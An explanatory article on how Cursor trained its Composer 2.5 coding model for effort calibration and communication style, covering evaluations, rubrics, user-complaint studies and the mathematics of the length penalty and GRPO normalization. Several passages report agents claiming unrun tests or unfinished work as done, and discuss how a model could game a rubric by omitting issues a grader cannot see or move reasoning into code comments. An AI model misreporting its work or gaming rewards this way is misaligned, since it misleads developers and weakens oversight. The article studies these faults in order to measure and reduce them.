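# Effort calibration and communication style as training goals for Cursor's Composer 2.5

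## What Cursor said about Composer 2.5, and the terms needed to follow it

Composer 2.5 is a large language model for software development. Cursor released it on 18 May 2026 for use inside its AI code editor, also called Cursor. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the model searches the project's files, changes them and runs commands until it judges the work done. In its launch post, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor reported that the model handled long tasks and complex instructions better than its predecessor, Composer 2. Cursor also reported progress on the model's communication style and effort calibration, and described the model as "more pleasant to collaborate with". It said that these qualities matter for how useful the model is in practice, but that existing benchmarks do not capture them well.

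Effort calibration means matching the thinking, tool calls and time spent to what the task needs. Cursor describes it similarly on its product page, saying that Composer 2.5 works harder on long-running problems and responds quickly to simple ones. Communication style is how the model explains, reports, asks and answers while it works with a user. Cursor has been vaguer about this goal. In the forum thread *What improvements have been made to Composer 2.5 compared to Composer 2*, it described the change only as clearer communication in responses.

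An agent can put too much or too little effort into a task. When a developer asks it to correct one misspelt word on a button, it does too much if it reads thirty files, drafts a plan, runs the whole test suite and returns six minutes later with a one-letter change. When the developer reports that a nightly job sometimes loses records, it does too little if it opens a single file, adds a line that retries the operation and declares the problem solved. A poor report can also spoil sound work. The agent might write that all tests pass when it ran only two of them, or list every file it opened and leave until the last line the only thing the developer has to do, which is to update the database before running the new code.

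One user reported too little effort from Composer 2.5 itself in Cursor's feedback thread, *Share your Thoughts on Composer 2.5!*. The model's first three answers to a complex engineering request were generic and thin. The fourth was thorough, after the user added only phrases such as "please think harder" to the request. The same user preferred the new model's tone to that of Composer 2, which had often seemed dry and sometimes antagonistic. This is thin evidence from someone's first minutes with the model, and the fourth answer might have been better anyway, since a model's answers vary between attempts. Still, the account illustrates the fault well, because the model could produce a thorough answer but did not do so until the user asked for more effort.

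A typical coding benchmark gives the model a task, runs tests on the code it returns and counts the passes, so it can miss effort calibration and communication style. In the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026), Cursor argued that such tests measure mainly whether code works, while developers also care about readability, waiting time, cost and the agent's behaviour during a session. Public benchmarks also tend to have longer task descriptions. The median length ranges from 1,185 to 3,055 characters in those Cursor looked at, compared with 390 in CursorBench, a benchmark it built from its own engineers' coding sessions. When a request spells everything out, the model has little to ask about and little room to misjudge how much work the user wants.

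Effort is easier to measure than communication style, since anyone can count the tokens, steps and dollars used per task. But those counts don't show whether the task needed them. Benchmarks don't capture these qualities well, which also weakens Cursor's claim to have improved them, because readers have to rely on the company's judgement and users' impressions.

### One bug fix, from request to final message

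A language model by itself only produces text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To fix a bug, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it instructions, tools and context. Composer 2's harness gave it a system message, the format for tool calls, information about recent files, the user's past messages and the current task. Its tools let it read and edit files, run shell commands, search the codebase by exact text or by meaning, and search the web. A coding agent is a language model that works on a codebase in this way, without human help, until it judges the task done.

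Suppose a developer in Sydney reports that an exported report has yesterday's date in its file name and asks an agent to fix it. The agent's first message contains a tool call to search for the code that builds the file name. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's context. In its second message, the agent opens the file the search found. One line there uses the date in Coordinated Universal Time, which on a Sydney morning is still the previous day. The agent changes the line to use local time in its third message and runs the export feature's tests in its fourth, and they pass. In its fifth message, the agent calls no tool and tells the developer what caused the wrong date, which line it changed and which tests it ran.

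Each of those messages, together with any tool calls in it, is a turn. A rollout is the complete attempt, from the request to the final message. This rollout has five turns, but Cursor notes that a rollout can span hundreds of thousands of tokens on hard tasks. Some rollouts don't end in changed code, because users also ask agents to answer questions, write plans or monitor long-running jobs. In those cases, the agent's messages are most of what the user gets.

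At every turn the agent could have done something else, such as skip the tests or open ten more files. The policy is the model as it is being trained, seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability, and so, token by token, gives a probability to each possible next action. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* writes this as

π(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, each a is an action the agent took and each y is what the tools returned. The expression stands for the probability of action aᵢ given everything that came before it. Because the agent draws its actions at random from these probabilities, the same request can lead to a different rollout each time.

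Reinforcement learning uses that variety. For Composer 2, Cursor sampled a problem, let the agent attempt it several times, scored the attempts and adjusted the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine the probabilities. The score of a rollout is its reward. Training makes the choices in rollouts with above-average rewards more likely and the choices in below-average ones less likely. Suppose the agent attempts the date fix four times, with a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. If three attempts pass, the average reward is 0.75, so each successful rollout is 0.25 above average and the failed one is 0.75 below. How much each rollout changes the weights depends on these differences.

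If all four rollouts pass, each scores 1, every difference from the average is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. This is true even if one rollout took five turns and another took forty, or if one ended in an accurate report and another in a false one. A reward based only on whether the code works therefore trains neither effort calibration nor communication style, except by accident. Developers who want to train them have to add to the reward or use another training signal.

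Adding even a small penalty for wasted effort can affect training too strongly. Some reinforcement learning methods take each reward's difference from the group average and divide it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four rollouts are all correct, and the penalty lowers one reward from 1 to 0.98. After the division, that rollout scores −1.73, the same as a failed rollout in a group of three passes and one failure. The model would learn to avoid a slight delay as strongly as it learns to avoid broken code. Cursor left this division out of Composer 2's training because it magnified small differences in behaviour among equally correct rollouts.

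### The two goals in earlier Composer models

Cursor had pursued both goals before May 2026. It released Composer 1 on 29 October 2025, the date of Willison's (2025) blog entry *Composer*. Cursor's own post, also titled *Composer*, says the company trained the model to choose tools efficiently and work in parallel where possible. Cursor also trained it against "unnecessary responses and claims made without evidence", which is effectively a communication goal. Composer 1.5 followed in February 2026 with adaptive thinking, Cursor's term in *Introducing Composer 1.5* for varying thinking time with the difficulty of the problem. Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026 with the technical report, which set out both goals under the heading of agent behaviour and explained how Cursor had trained for them.

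Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 start from the same model, Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI has made public. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for any one token. Cursor first trained it further on a large body of text, mostly code, and then applied reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools and harness structure that users have. Because the two models share a starting point, any difference between them must come from Cursor's own training, but that training changed in several ways. Between the two releases Cursor scaled up training, used 25 times as many synthetic tasks and introduced a new method for correcting behaviour. Harder tasks alone might teach a model something about when to keep working, and Cursor has not separated their effect on effort or communication from that of the new method.

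### What Cursor has disclosed

The new method is targeted textual feedback, which corrects one message by training the model towards what it would have written if it had seen a short hint. In the launch post, Cursor wrote that it had applied the method to a variety of behaviours, "from coding style to model communication", but did not explain how it had trained effort calibration. In its forum announcement, *Composer 2.5 is now live!*, Cursor lists effort calibration, tool use and communication style among the things the method lets it shape.

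Cursor's own statements are therefore almost the only evidence that it used hints to train effort. Neither text quotes a hint about effort, explains how Cursor chose which messages to correct, or compares the model with and without the corrections. The one worked example is a call to an unavailable tool, which is a mistake in a single turn. Problems with effort are harder to locate, because a rollout can be far too long even when every turn in it looks reasonable. It would then be unclear where to insert a hint about a single turn.

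Cursor has published a detailed method for training effort only for Composer 2. It subtracted a length penalty from the reward, and this penalty grew with the thinking, tool calls and turns a rollout used. For communication, Cursor added auxiliary rewards, which are rewards for something other than solving the task. It named what these rewards covered but did not give their wording or weight.

Some form of length penalty likely shaped Composer 2.5 as well. The newsletter article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, states that Cursor followed the Composer 2 recipe and added to it. This is consistent with Cursor's launch post, which presents the hints as an addition to the existing training stack and says the broader reinforcement learning objective stayed in place. But the post does not list the parts of that objective, so quoting Composer 2's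 formula as a description of Composer 2.5 would be a mistake.

### From Cursor to Grok Build

Composer 2.5 was the last model Cursor announced before its work merged with that of SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The two became partners in April 2026 in a deal that gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. SpaceX exercised that right shortly after its stock market listing, as Constellation Research reported in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026). Grok 4.5, which Cursor and SpaceXAI trained jointly, came out on 8 July. Its training data included trillions of tokens recording how developers and agents work with code. Cursor contrasted Grok 4.5 with Composer 2.5, which it had trained as a coding specialist.

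SpaceX completed the purchase in August; Cursor (2026) announced it on the 14th, two days after the release of Grok 4.6. On 30 November SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build. Bonifacic reported that day in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) that the editor kept its agent harness. According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), the same harness now also runs SpaceX's terminal coding tool. The Composer name has not changed so far. In early December Cursor's *Composer* page carried a banner with the new brand and still offered Composer 2.5 as the line's current model.

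## Turning good effort and good communication into behaviour that can be graded

To train or test an agent's working style, its developer has to break the general impression it makes into specific behaviours that a grader (a person or another language model) can mark from the record of a session. One such behaviour is editing a file when the user had only asked a question. Two people watching the same session are less likely to disagree about whether that happened than about whether the agent was pleasant to work with.

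The *Composer 2 Technical Report* names five areas of behaviour that Cursor tests separately, in what it calls targeted evaluations. To build them, Cursor chose a dimension of behaviour that matters, selected cases that bring the behaviour out, and wrote a rubric, a list of criteria for marking the result. The report describes each evaluation in about a clause and gives no cases, rubrics or scores, so the examples below are illustrations.

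### The five targeted evaluations

The intent evaluation covers ambiguous prompts. A developer who writes "make the login faster" may want a quicker server or fewer steps for the person logging in. A rubric could give the agent marks for checking the codebase for evidence, choosing the reading that the evidence supports, and telling the developer which reading it chose.

The instruction-following evaluation covers system prompts, user prompts, rules and skills. Rules are standing instructions that developers save with a project, such as "never edit generated files". Skills are reusable instructions for a particular kind of task. An agent may have to obey several of these at once, and an instruction it read at the start still applies forty turns later.

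The eager editing evaluation consists of questions the agent should answer without changing code. If a developer asks why a function retries three times, the agent should only explain, and an edit counts against it even if the edit improves the function. A grader can check for edits by comparing the files before and after. The rubric also has to cover the quality of the explanation, because otherwise an agent could pass by doing nothing.

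The code quality evaluation covers both code and comments. Comments are partly communication, since a good one tells a later reader why a line is there rather than repeating what it does. The interruption evaluation tests how the agent responds when a user stops it partway through a rollout or gives feedback. For example, if the agent is renaming a database column and the developer interrupts to say the old name has to stay, the agent should undo the renaming, keep any work the correction doesn't affect, and continue.

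None of the five directly measures effort, and Cursor records only totals such as tokens, time and cost on CursorBench. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, includes a rubric that comes closer. It has six categories of bad behaviour, one of them inefficiency, and scores each item from 0 to 4. An agent loses marks for making many low-value tool calls, for repeating a command that keeps failing, and for leaving the user to run a check it could have run itself. The first two are signs of too much effort and the last of too little. A grader can find all three in the record without knowing how long the task should have taken.

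### What public benchmarks leave out

These behaviours have little chance to appear in public benchmarks, where long prompts leave little to interpret and solutions are short. The median CursorBench solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, two widely used sets of problems from open-source projects. With a ten-line fix, the agent has less to explain and fewer chances to stray from the request.

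Some CursorBench requests are extremely short. One task is a stack trace, which lists the function calls under way when a program failed, followed by the word "fix". According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Cursor's evaluation work, the model has to infer what the user wants, find the cause and check its own change. In another task, the user blames the wrong module, which tests whether the model challenges that assumption or follows it into a dead end. An agent that has learned only to be agreeable would do badly on this task.

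The Composer 2 report includes a third example. A developer complains that a program reported failure after three attempts at a job, even though the second and third had succeeded. The agent gets this complaint, a pointer to the code and access to the logs, which also contain unrelated warnings. The build tool causes the bug by translating one keyword into code that carries an old error over from one attempt to the next. An agent that settles for the first plausible explanation will fix the wrong thing. The task also tests effort, because the complaint doesn't indicate how much investigation is needed.

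*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) describes a public test that resembles the wrong-module task. A user insists on something that the project's own documentation contradicts. The test was run six times on each of 14 combinations of model and harness. OpenAI's Codex went along with the user without mentioning the contradiction every time, and Anthropic's Claude Code never did. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six replies in Google's own harness and in all six in OpenCode. Six replies are very few, but the comparison suggests that the harness affects whether an agent mentions the contradiction, so a result from one harness may not carry over to another.

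CursorBench is biased because its tasks come from Cursor's engineers, who know their codebase and use agents all day. A one-word request may be normal for them but unusual for a beginner. Studies of other developers can therefore help check whether Cursor chose the right behaviours.

### What developers want from agents

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of complaints. It covers 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code repositories, including at least 3,234 in Cursor. A language model searched the sessions for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and a second pass removed unsupported cases, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine. The table sets the categories of episode beside the parts of Cursor's testing that seem closest to them. An episode can belong to more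 than one category.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Closest Cursor evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% | Instruction following |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | Intent |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | None named |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | CursorBench |
| Misdiagnosed the project or problem | 12% | CursorBench |
| Went beyond the request | 10% | Eager editing, in part |
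| Ran malformed commands | 3% | None named |

The match is good except for false reports. These were common, and typically the agent said it had succeeded at something it had not finished or checked. Cursor knew of this problem, since it had trained the first Composer not to make claims without evidence, but none of its five evaluations is named for it. Tang and colleagues found that episodes became rarer per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, but that broken instructions and false reports made up a growing share of them. They suggest that training rewards may favour correct code because it is easier to measure.

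These figures include only problems that developers complained about in the conversation. They leave out any small bug that a developer fixed without mentioning it, so the study probably understates faulty code relative to violated instructions.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against its output in 45.7%, while the agent asked for clarification in only about 3%. Yet a language model that rated each session's success from 0 to 100 gave 87.5% of all sessions at least 50. Users often got what they wanted but had to keep correcting the agent, and a simple pass rate would not show those corrections. The most common specific request was for help in understanding existing code (18.2% of prompts,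 against 12.1% for writing new code), so it makes sense to test whether an agent can answer a question without editing. The two log studies are not fully independent, because Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of their sessions from an earlier release of SWE-chat.

Developers also seem uneasy when an agent does a lot at once. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), participants stopped the agent early in 39% of responses with more than three actions, but in only 9% of shorter ones. This may be because long responses came from harder tasks or gave participants more time to step in, but some participants did say they were worried about losing track of the changes. The experienced developers in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) enjoyed working with agents but preferred to stay in charge.

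Surveys can collect users' reasons for stepping in, which logs often don't show. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, recruiting them through social media, referrals and a paid research panel. The most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changes beyond the request (51%). Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. Asked about recurring problems, 41% said that agents often claimed to be finished when parts were missing or broken. The answers rely on memory and the sample is not representative, but the results broadly agree with the logs.

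*From Correctness to Collaboration* (Dong, Sampath et al., 2025) analysed 91 files of standing instructions that engineers at a large technology company had written for their coding agent. It sorted the instructions into 15 behaviours, including keeping to the task, checking one's own work, asking for help when unsure and communicating effectively. Engineers seldom asked for working code, which they took for granted. Files like these tend to record what an agent gets wrong by default, so they are a good source of rubric criteria but a poor guide to how much each criterion matters.

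### Writing and using a rubric

"Communicates well" is a poor criterion because graders will interpret it differently. In a study by Tang and colleagues, both human and model graders did better at labelling a visible event than at explaining it. Two researchers who independently labelled the same episodes agreed in 92% of cases on whether the conversation showed the problem being resolved, but in only 65% on what had caused it. A language model matched their final labels 96% of the time on resolution and 72% on cause.

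A rubric also has to settle borderline cases in advance. For example, *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to classify whether a user's message pushes back against an agent. The possible answers are corrected, interrupted, redirected and none. A question that casts doubt on the agent's choice counts as a correction, but a request for an explanation does not. The instructions also rule out judging from tone alone.

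The sample rubric below applies the same approach to an agent's final report. Each criterion is worth up to 2 marks.

| Criterion | 2 marks | 1 mark | 0 marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test claims | All match the command log | Too vague to check | Claims a check the agent did not run |
| Disclosure | Names missing tests and known side effects | Names one of these | Names neither |
| Result | Gives the cause and the change | Gives one of these | Gives neither |
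| Length | Every sentence is useful to the developer | One sentence could go | Two or more could go |

Suppose the agent has fixed the wrong date in the export's file name. It changed one line and ran the 12 export tests, out of 312 tests in the project. It also noticed that a nightly email job uses the same function. Message A reads:

> Great news! I've fixed the date in your export file names by switching to local time, and all tests pass. To get there, I searched the codebase, read the export module and reviewed the date helpers. Let me know if you'd like any further improvements!

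Message B reads:

> The file name used the UTC date, which is still yesterday's date during the morning in Sydney. I changed one line in the export code to use local time, and the 12 export tests pass. I did not run the project's other 300 tests. The nightly email job uses the same function, so the dates in its file names will change too. I also read the date helpers, which needed no changes.

Message A scores 1 out of 8. It gets a mark for naming the change, but it leaves out the cause, claims 300 test results the agent doesn't have and doesn't mention the email job. The greeting, the account of the search and the closing offer could all be cut. Such offers rarely help. In the sessions behind *Why AI Agents Still Need You*, the agent ended 62% of its responses with suggestions for what to do next, and participants took up only 7% of those suggestions. Message B scores 7, losing a mark for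 its last sentence.

The test claims are the easiest part to grade because a program can compare them with the command log. Parikh used this method on 18 runs of each agent, looking for claims of passing tests that the agent had never run, destructive commands missing from its report, and edits followed by almost no explanation. Most agents had no runs with these problems, but Google's Gemini CLI had five and Claude Code had two. Disclosure is harder to grade. To give Message B full marks, the grader has to know that the email job matters, and a grader who sees only the message wouldn't notice if it were left out. If a developer also used the rubric as a training reward, a model could exploit this by omitting problems the grader can't see.

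### Where the criteria conflict

Message B is longer than Message A because it discloses more. The sample rubric allows for this by penalising only useless sentences, but a simpler rule that rewarded fewer words would not. Such a rule might give Message B 1 mark for length and give 2 marks to a shorter version without the disclosures. If Message B also earned 2 marks for disclosure and the shorter version earned none, Message B would score higher with equal weights, by 3 marks to 2. If length counted three times, the shorter version would score higher, by 6 to 5, so the weights matter as much as the wording of the criteria.

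Developers ask for brevity. One of the instruction files that Dong and colleagues studied forbids the agent to begin a message with "Great" or "Certainly" and requires it to be direct. Coding agents' system prompts contain similar demands. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code, reports that an April version of the prompt for Mistral's agent, Vibe, opened with "CRITICAL: Users complain you are too verbose". An agent could obey that line by dropping either the greeting or the list of tests it had skipped, and the line doesn't specify which. The Qwen Team's rubric is clearer about what must stay. Under it, graders should not penalise an agent heavily for an incomplete repair if the agent says which checks it ran and which it did not, and doesn't claim to have solved the whole problem. Agents also lose marks for long silences during slow operations.

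An agent can waste a developer's time either by asking a question or by guessing wrong. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of respondents wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. But *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research showing that developers can take 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture or security work. If a question takes up 10 minutes of the developer's time and a wrong guess wastes 40, the agent should ask only if its chance of guessing wrong is above one in four. Dong and colleagues quote a rule that reduces the time lost to questions. The agent should offer two to four suggested answers with each question, and not ask at all if its tools can find the answer.

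The Qwen rubric gives a low score to an agent that guesses when the request is ambiguous, and also to one that keeps asking about clear requirements. It gives the lowest scores to an agent that ignores the user's stated preference, for example by pausing for confirmation after the user has told it to go ahead. The rubric doesn't define how ambiguous a request has to be before a question is justified, so the grader has to decide.

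Mistral took a different approach in a later version of Vibe's prompt, which ranks instructions by where they come from. Critical instructions rank highest, followed by the user's own instructions, those saved in the project, the user's general settings and the prompt's defaults. If the project's saved instructions are to ask before every change but the user says not to, the agent should go ahead without asking. A ranking like this is easier to check than a judgement about balance. But it doesn't resolve cases where one user wants both a short report and a full account of what the agent left untested, or where nobody has given a relevant instruction.

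Developers also disagree about how far an agent should stray from the request. Some of the files that Dong and colleagues studied have instructions to leave unrelated code alone, while others have instructions to leave the code cleaner than the agent found it. The Qwen rubric gives full marks for the smallest sufficient change and one mark less for harmless tidying. Cursor may well have made similar choices in its own rubrics, but it has not published them. It describes Composer 2.5 as more pleasant to work with, but this does not show which side of each conflict it trained the model to favour.

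## Charging the model for effort: the length penalty

A program can measure effort by counting, without the grader and rubric needed to judge a report. Composer 2's length penalty uses such counts, so if two rollouts produce equally good code, the one that took less effort scores higher. Cursor wanted quick answers to easy requests and longer thought on hard ones, so it chose a penalty that rises steeply over the first few steps and more gently after that.

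### What the penalty counts

Cursor gives the penalty in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* as

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where x is the effort in a rollout, and k and q are constants that set the shape of the curve. Effort here is a weighted sum of six quantities: thinking tokens, tokens in tool calls, tokens that the tools return, tokens in the final message, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. Cursor has not published the weights, the two constants, or how heavily the penalty counts against success.

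The sum counts turns and tool calls separately, so an agent can lower x by making several calls in one turn. Suppose an agent has to read ten files, and each turn adds 1 unit to x and each tool call adds 0.2. Reading the files one at a time takes ten turns and ten calls, or 12 units. Requesting all ten in a single turn takes one turn and ten calls, or 3 units. The agent reads the same text either way, but with a single turn the user waits for one round trip instead of ten.

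The weights also affect where a model puts its effort. If thinking tokens have a higher weight than tool-call tokens, a model can lower x by moving its reasoning into the code it writes. Cursor saw Composer 2 leave long chains of thought in code comments during training, but did not link this to the penalty.

The length penalty also applies to the final message, so it can discourage honesty. An agent that lists the tests it skipped writes a longer message than one that leaves them out, and its reward is slightly lower unless another part of the reward makes up the difference. Cursor's auxiliary rewards for communication may or may not be large enough to do this.

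### A price that falls as the work goes on

The slope of the curve gives the price of a little more effort. Differentiating C with respect to x cancels both the k and the (1 − q) in the denominator and leaves

C′(x) = (1 + kx)^(−q)

The slope is 1 at x = 0 for any values of the constants, and it falls as x grows if q is above zero. Cursor chose this shape because users notice every extra step on a task that needs only a few tool calls but hardly notice one more on a task that needs hundreds.

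The constant q controls how far the slope of the penalty falls as effort grows. With q = 0, the slope is always 1 and the penalty is linear, C(x) = x, so every unit of effort adds the same amount. As q approaches 1, the penalty approaches the logarithmic form ln(1 + kx)/k, and each doubling of a large effort adds about the same amount. If q is above 1, the total penalty can never exceed 1/(k(q − 1)), so further effort in a very long rollout eventually adds almost nothing. The constant k controls how soon the slope falls. With q = 0.5, the slope has halved when kx reaches 3, which takes 3 units of effort if k is 1 and 30 units if k is 0.1.

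The numbers in this example are invented. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, C(x) = 2(√(1 + x) − 1). A rollout's reward is 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus 0.01 × C(x) in either case. The agent can run one more check, which takes 4 units of effort and raises its chance of success by one percentage point. This adds 0.01 to its expected reward before the penalty.

If the agent has done nothing yet, the check moves x from 0 to 4 and adds 0.01 × 2(√5 − 1), or about 0.025, to the penalty. That is more than the check is worth, so training discourages it. If the agent has already used 99 units, the check moves x from 99 to 103 and adds only 0.01 × 2(√104 − √100), or about 0.004, which is less than the check is worth. The added penalty equals the check's worth when the agent has used about 13 units.

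The table repeats the calculation for other values of q, with everything else the same.

| q | Cost of the check at x = 0 | Cost of the check at x = 99 | Total penalty at x = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.18 |
| Near 1 (logarithmic) | 0.016 | 0.0004 | 0.05 |

Under the linear penalty, the check is never worth its penalty, and a success that took 99 units receives almost no reward. Cutting the linear penalty to a tenth would lower the penalty for the check to 0.004 everywhere, which would make the check worthwhile even on the easiest task. So no single linear rate discourages the check early and allows it late.

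### Comparing rollouts of the same prompt

The penalty affects training only by changing how a rollout's reward compares with the average for rollouts of the same prompt. The difference between the two is called the rollout's advantage. Cursor used a fixed number of rollouts per prompt but has not said what it was. A co-founder of the company that ran the model during training mentions 16 and 128 as examples in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast with Composer 2's research lead.

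When some rollouts in a group succeed and others fail, the difference between a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure far outweighs a penalty of a few hundredths. If all of them succeed, effort is the only thing that distinguishes their rewards, apart from any auxiliary rewards. For example, four successful rollouts with penalties of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 receive rewards of 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95. The average is 0.965, so the advantages are 0.015, 0.005, −0.005 and −0.015, and training slightly favours the shorter rollouts.

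Such groups become more common as a model improves. Cursor says that during reinforcement learning Composer reaches a point where it gets most training problems right. From then on, a growing share of the groups can teach the model only to use less effort. This is useful up to a point, because the model can most safely learn to do less on tasks it always solves. But if most groups are like this, the model mostly learns to be brief.

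Harder tasks restore the balance, and Cursor added them when training both models. For Composer 2, it identified harder problems by simple signs, such as how many turns and thinking tokens the rollouts had used. This treats effort as a measure of difficulty, which is reasonable on average but misclassifies an easy problem as hard if the model tends to spend unnecessary effort on it.

### Why Composer 2 does not divide by the standard deviation

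The standard form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step Cursor left out. In the group of four successes, the population standard deviation is about 0.011, so the division would raise the largest advantage from 0.015 to about 1.34. That is more than the advantage of 1 that each success gets, after the same division, in a group with two successes, two failures and no penalty.

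Making the penalty smaller doesn't help. If all four penalties were a tenth as large, the advantages and the standard deviation would both shrink to a tenth, and the result would still be 1.34. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) derives a general version of this for a prompt on which every answer is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. Here α is the strength of the penalty, which is meant to control the trade-off between length and accuracy. The shortest answer's reward is α/2 above the average and the standard deviation is α/√12, so after division its advantage is √3, or about 1.73, for any α.

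They also tested the effect by training a model on mathematics problems with the division switched on. Answers shortened very quickly, and accuracy fell sharply. Without the division, they could trade length against accuracy in small steps by changing α.

With only two rollouts, the distortion erases the size of the gap between their rewards. Each reward lies half the gap away from the average, and the standard deviation is also half the gap, so the advantages are always 1 and −1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) makes the general point that, in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference. A rollout that saved a single token would get the same advantage as one that saved an hour.

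The division does much less harm when rewards are only 0 or 1, because a group of equal rewards then has no differences to magnify. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment with such rewards, using a small model, school mathematics problems and no length penalty. Removing both the division and the length standardization discussed below raised accuracy from 0.526 to 0.529 in one run and 0.544 in another, which is within the variation between runs. The case for leaving out the division therefore applies mostly to graded rewards such as Cursor's.

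Leaving out the division makes the updates to the model less biased but more variable from one batch to the next, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). There are at least two ways to keep some form of division without the distortion.

One option is to divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch of prompts. A batch normally contains both failures and successes, so its standard deviation is large, and dividing by it keeps small differences in effort small. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared division by group with division by batch on a 7-billion-parameter model, using a crude penalty that gave no reward to any answer over a set length. Accuracy kept falling as answers shortened under division by group, but under division by batch it began to recover after about 100 training steps and ended around 3% higher for roughly the same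 number of tokens. They attribute the difference to noise that the cut-off adds to the rewards, not to groups in which every answer is correct, so the result supports Cursor's choice only indirectly.

The other is to discard the groups in which every rollout succeeds. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *FrogNano*, when they trained a 4-billion-parameter coding agent at Microsoft Research. They still divided rewards by each group's standard deviation, but discarded groups with identical test results before applying the length penalty. In the remaining groups, failures keep the standard deviation large. If two successes score 0.98 and 0.95 and two failures score 0, division leaves the successes only about 0.06 apart, compared with about 2.7 for the same two rewards in the group of four successes.

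This is safe, but it discards the clearest signal about wasted effort, which comes from tasks the agent always solves. Cursor's approach keeps that signal but weakens it. That seems better for a product whose users often make small requests, provided the penalty is weak enough not to outweigh everything else when tasks the agent always solves are common.

### Why it drops the length standardization term

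Standard GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution to training by the number of tokens the model wrote, so that long and short rollouts count equally. Training therefore discourages each token of a long failure less than each token of a short one. If two failed rollouts each have an advantage of −0.5, and one has 1,000 tokens and the other 10,000, each token gets a push of −0.0005 in the shorter rollout and −0.00005 in the longer one.

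For successes with a positive advantage, the bias instead favors short responses, which are reinforced more strongly. Together, these effects make right answers shorter and wrong answers longer. A coding agent trained this way might stop early when the task is going well and ramble when it is stuck. Dividing by length also weakens the length penalty where it should be strongest. In a group of four successes, the longest gets a negative advantage because of its length, and the division then shrinks that advantage for the same reason.

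Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and proposed the variant that Composer 2 follows, which omits both divisions. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with each version. Under standard GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after reward gains had slowed. Without the two divisions, length grew more slowly, and wrong answers on the test problems became substantially shorter. The comparison does not show how much each division contributed, because they removed both together, but only the division by length directly favours long wrong answers.

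Unlike some developers, Cursor also kept rollouts in the training data when they exceeded the maximum length. In small trials, it saw no benefit from ignoring these rollouts, and it cites other researchers who found that ignoring them made output grow too quickly.

### Does the penalty follow difficulty?

The formula doesn't measure how hard a task is. The penalty for the next step depends only on the effort already spent and shrinks as that effort grows, so an agent that wastes effort on an easy task is penalized less for each further unit it wastes. With the invented settings above, 4 needless units add 0.025 to the penalty at the start of a rollout but only 0.004 after 99 wasted units.

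Comparing rollouts answers much of this objection. Each further step adds less to the penalty, but the total keeps rising. A rollout that fixes the bug in 5 units has a penalty of about 0.03, while one that takes 99 units to reach the same fix has a penalty of 0.18. Both start from the same prompt, so the task is equally hard, and the shorter success scores higher by 0.15. On a task that really does need 99 units, there is no 5-unit success to compare the longer one with.

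This works only if the model sometimes finds the short route, because if every rollout of a prompt wastes effort in the same way, the group contains nothing better to learn from. The penalty also works less well on long tasks. Forty wasted units reduce the reward by about 0.09 if the task needs 4, but by only 0.02 if it needs 400. Cursor accepted this when it chose the curve. A user waiting for a long job may not mind the extra 40 units, but they cost the same to run on either task.

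Arora and Zanette found some evidence that a length penalty can teach a model to save effort where less is needed. At one setting, their model used 77% fewer tokens on school mathematics than a version trained without the penalty, but only 22% fewer on competition problems. Unlike Cursor's formula, their penalty adjusts to each question by comparing an answer's length with the average length of correct answers to that question. Mathematics problems also have a single answer that a program can check, unlike most requests to a coding agent.

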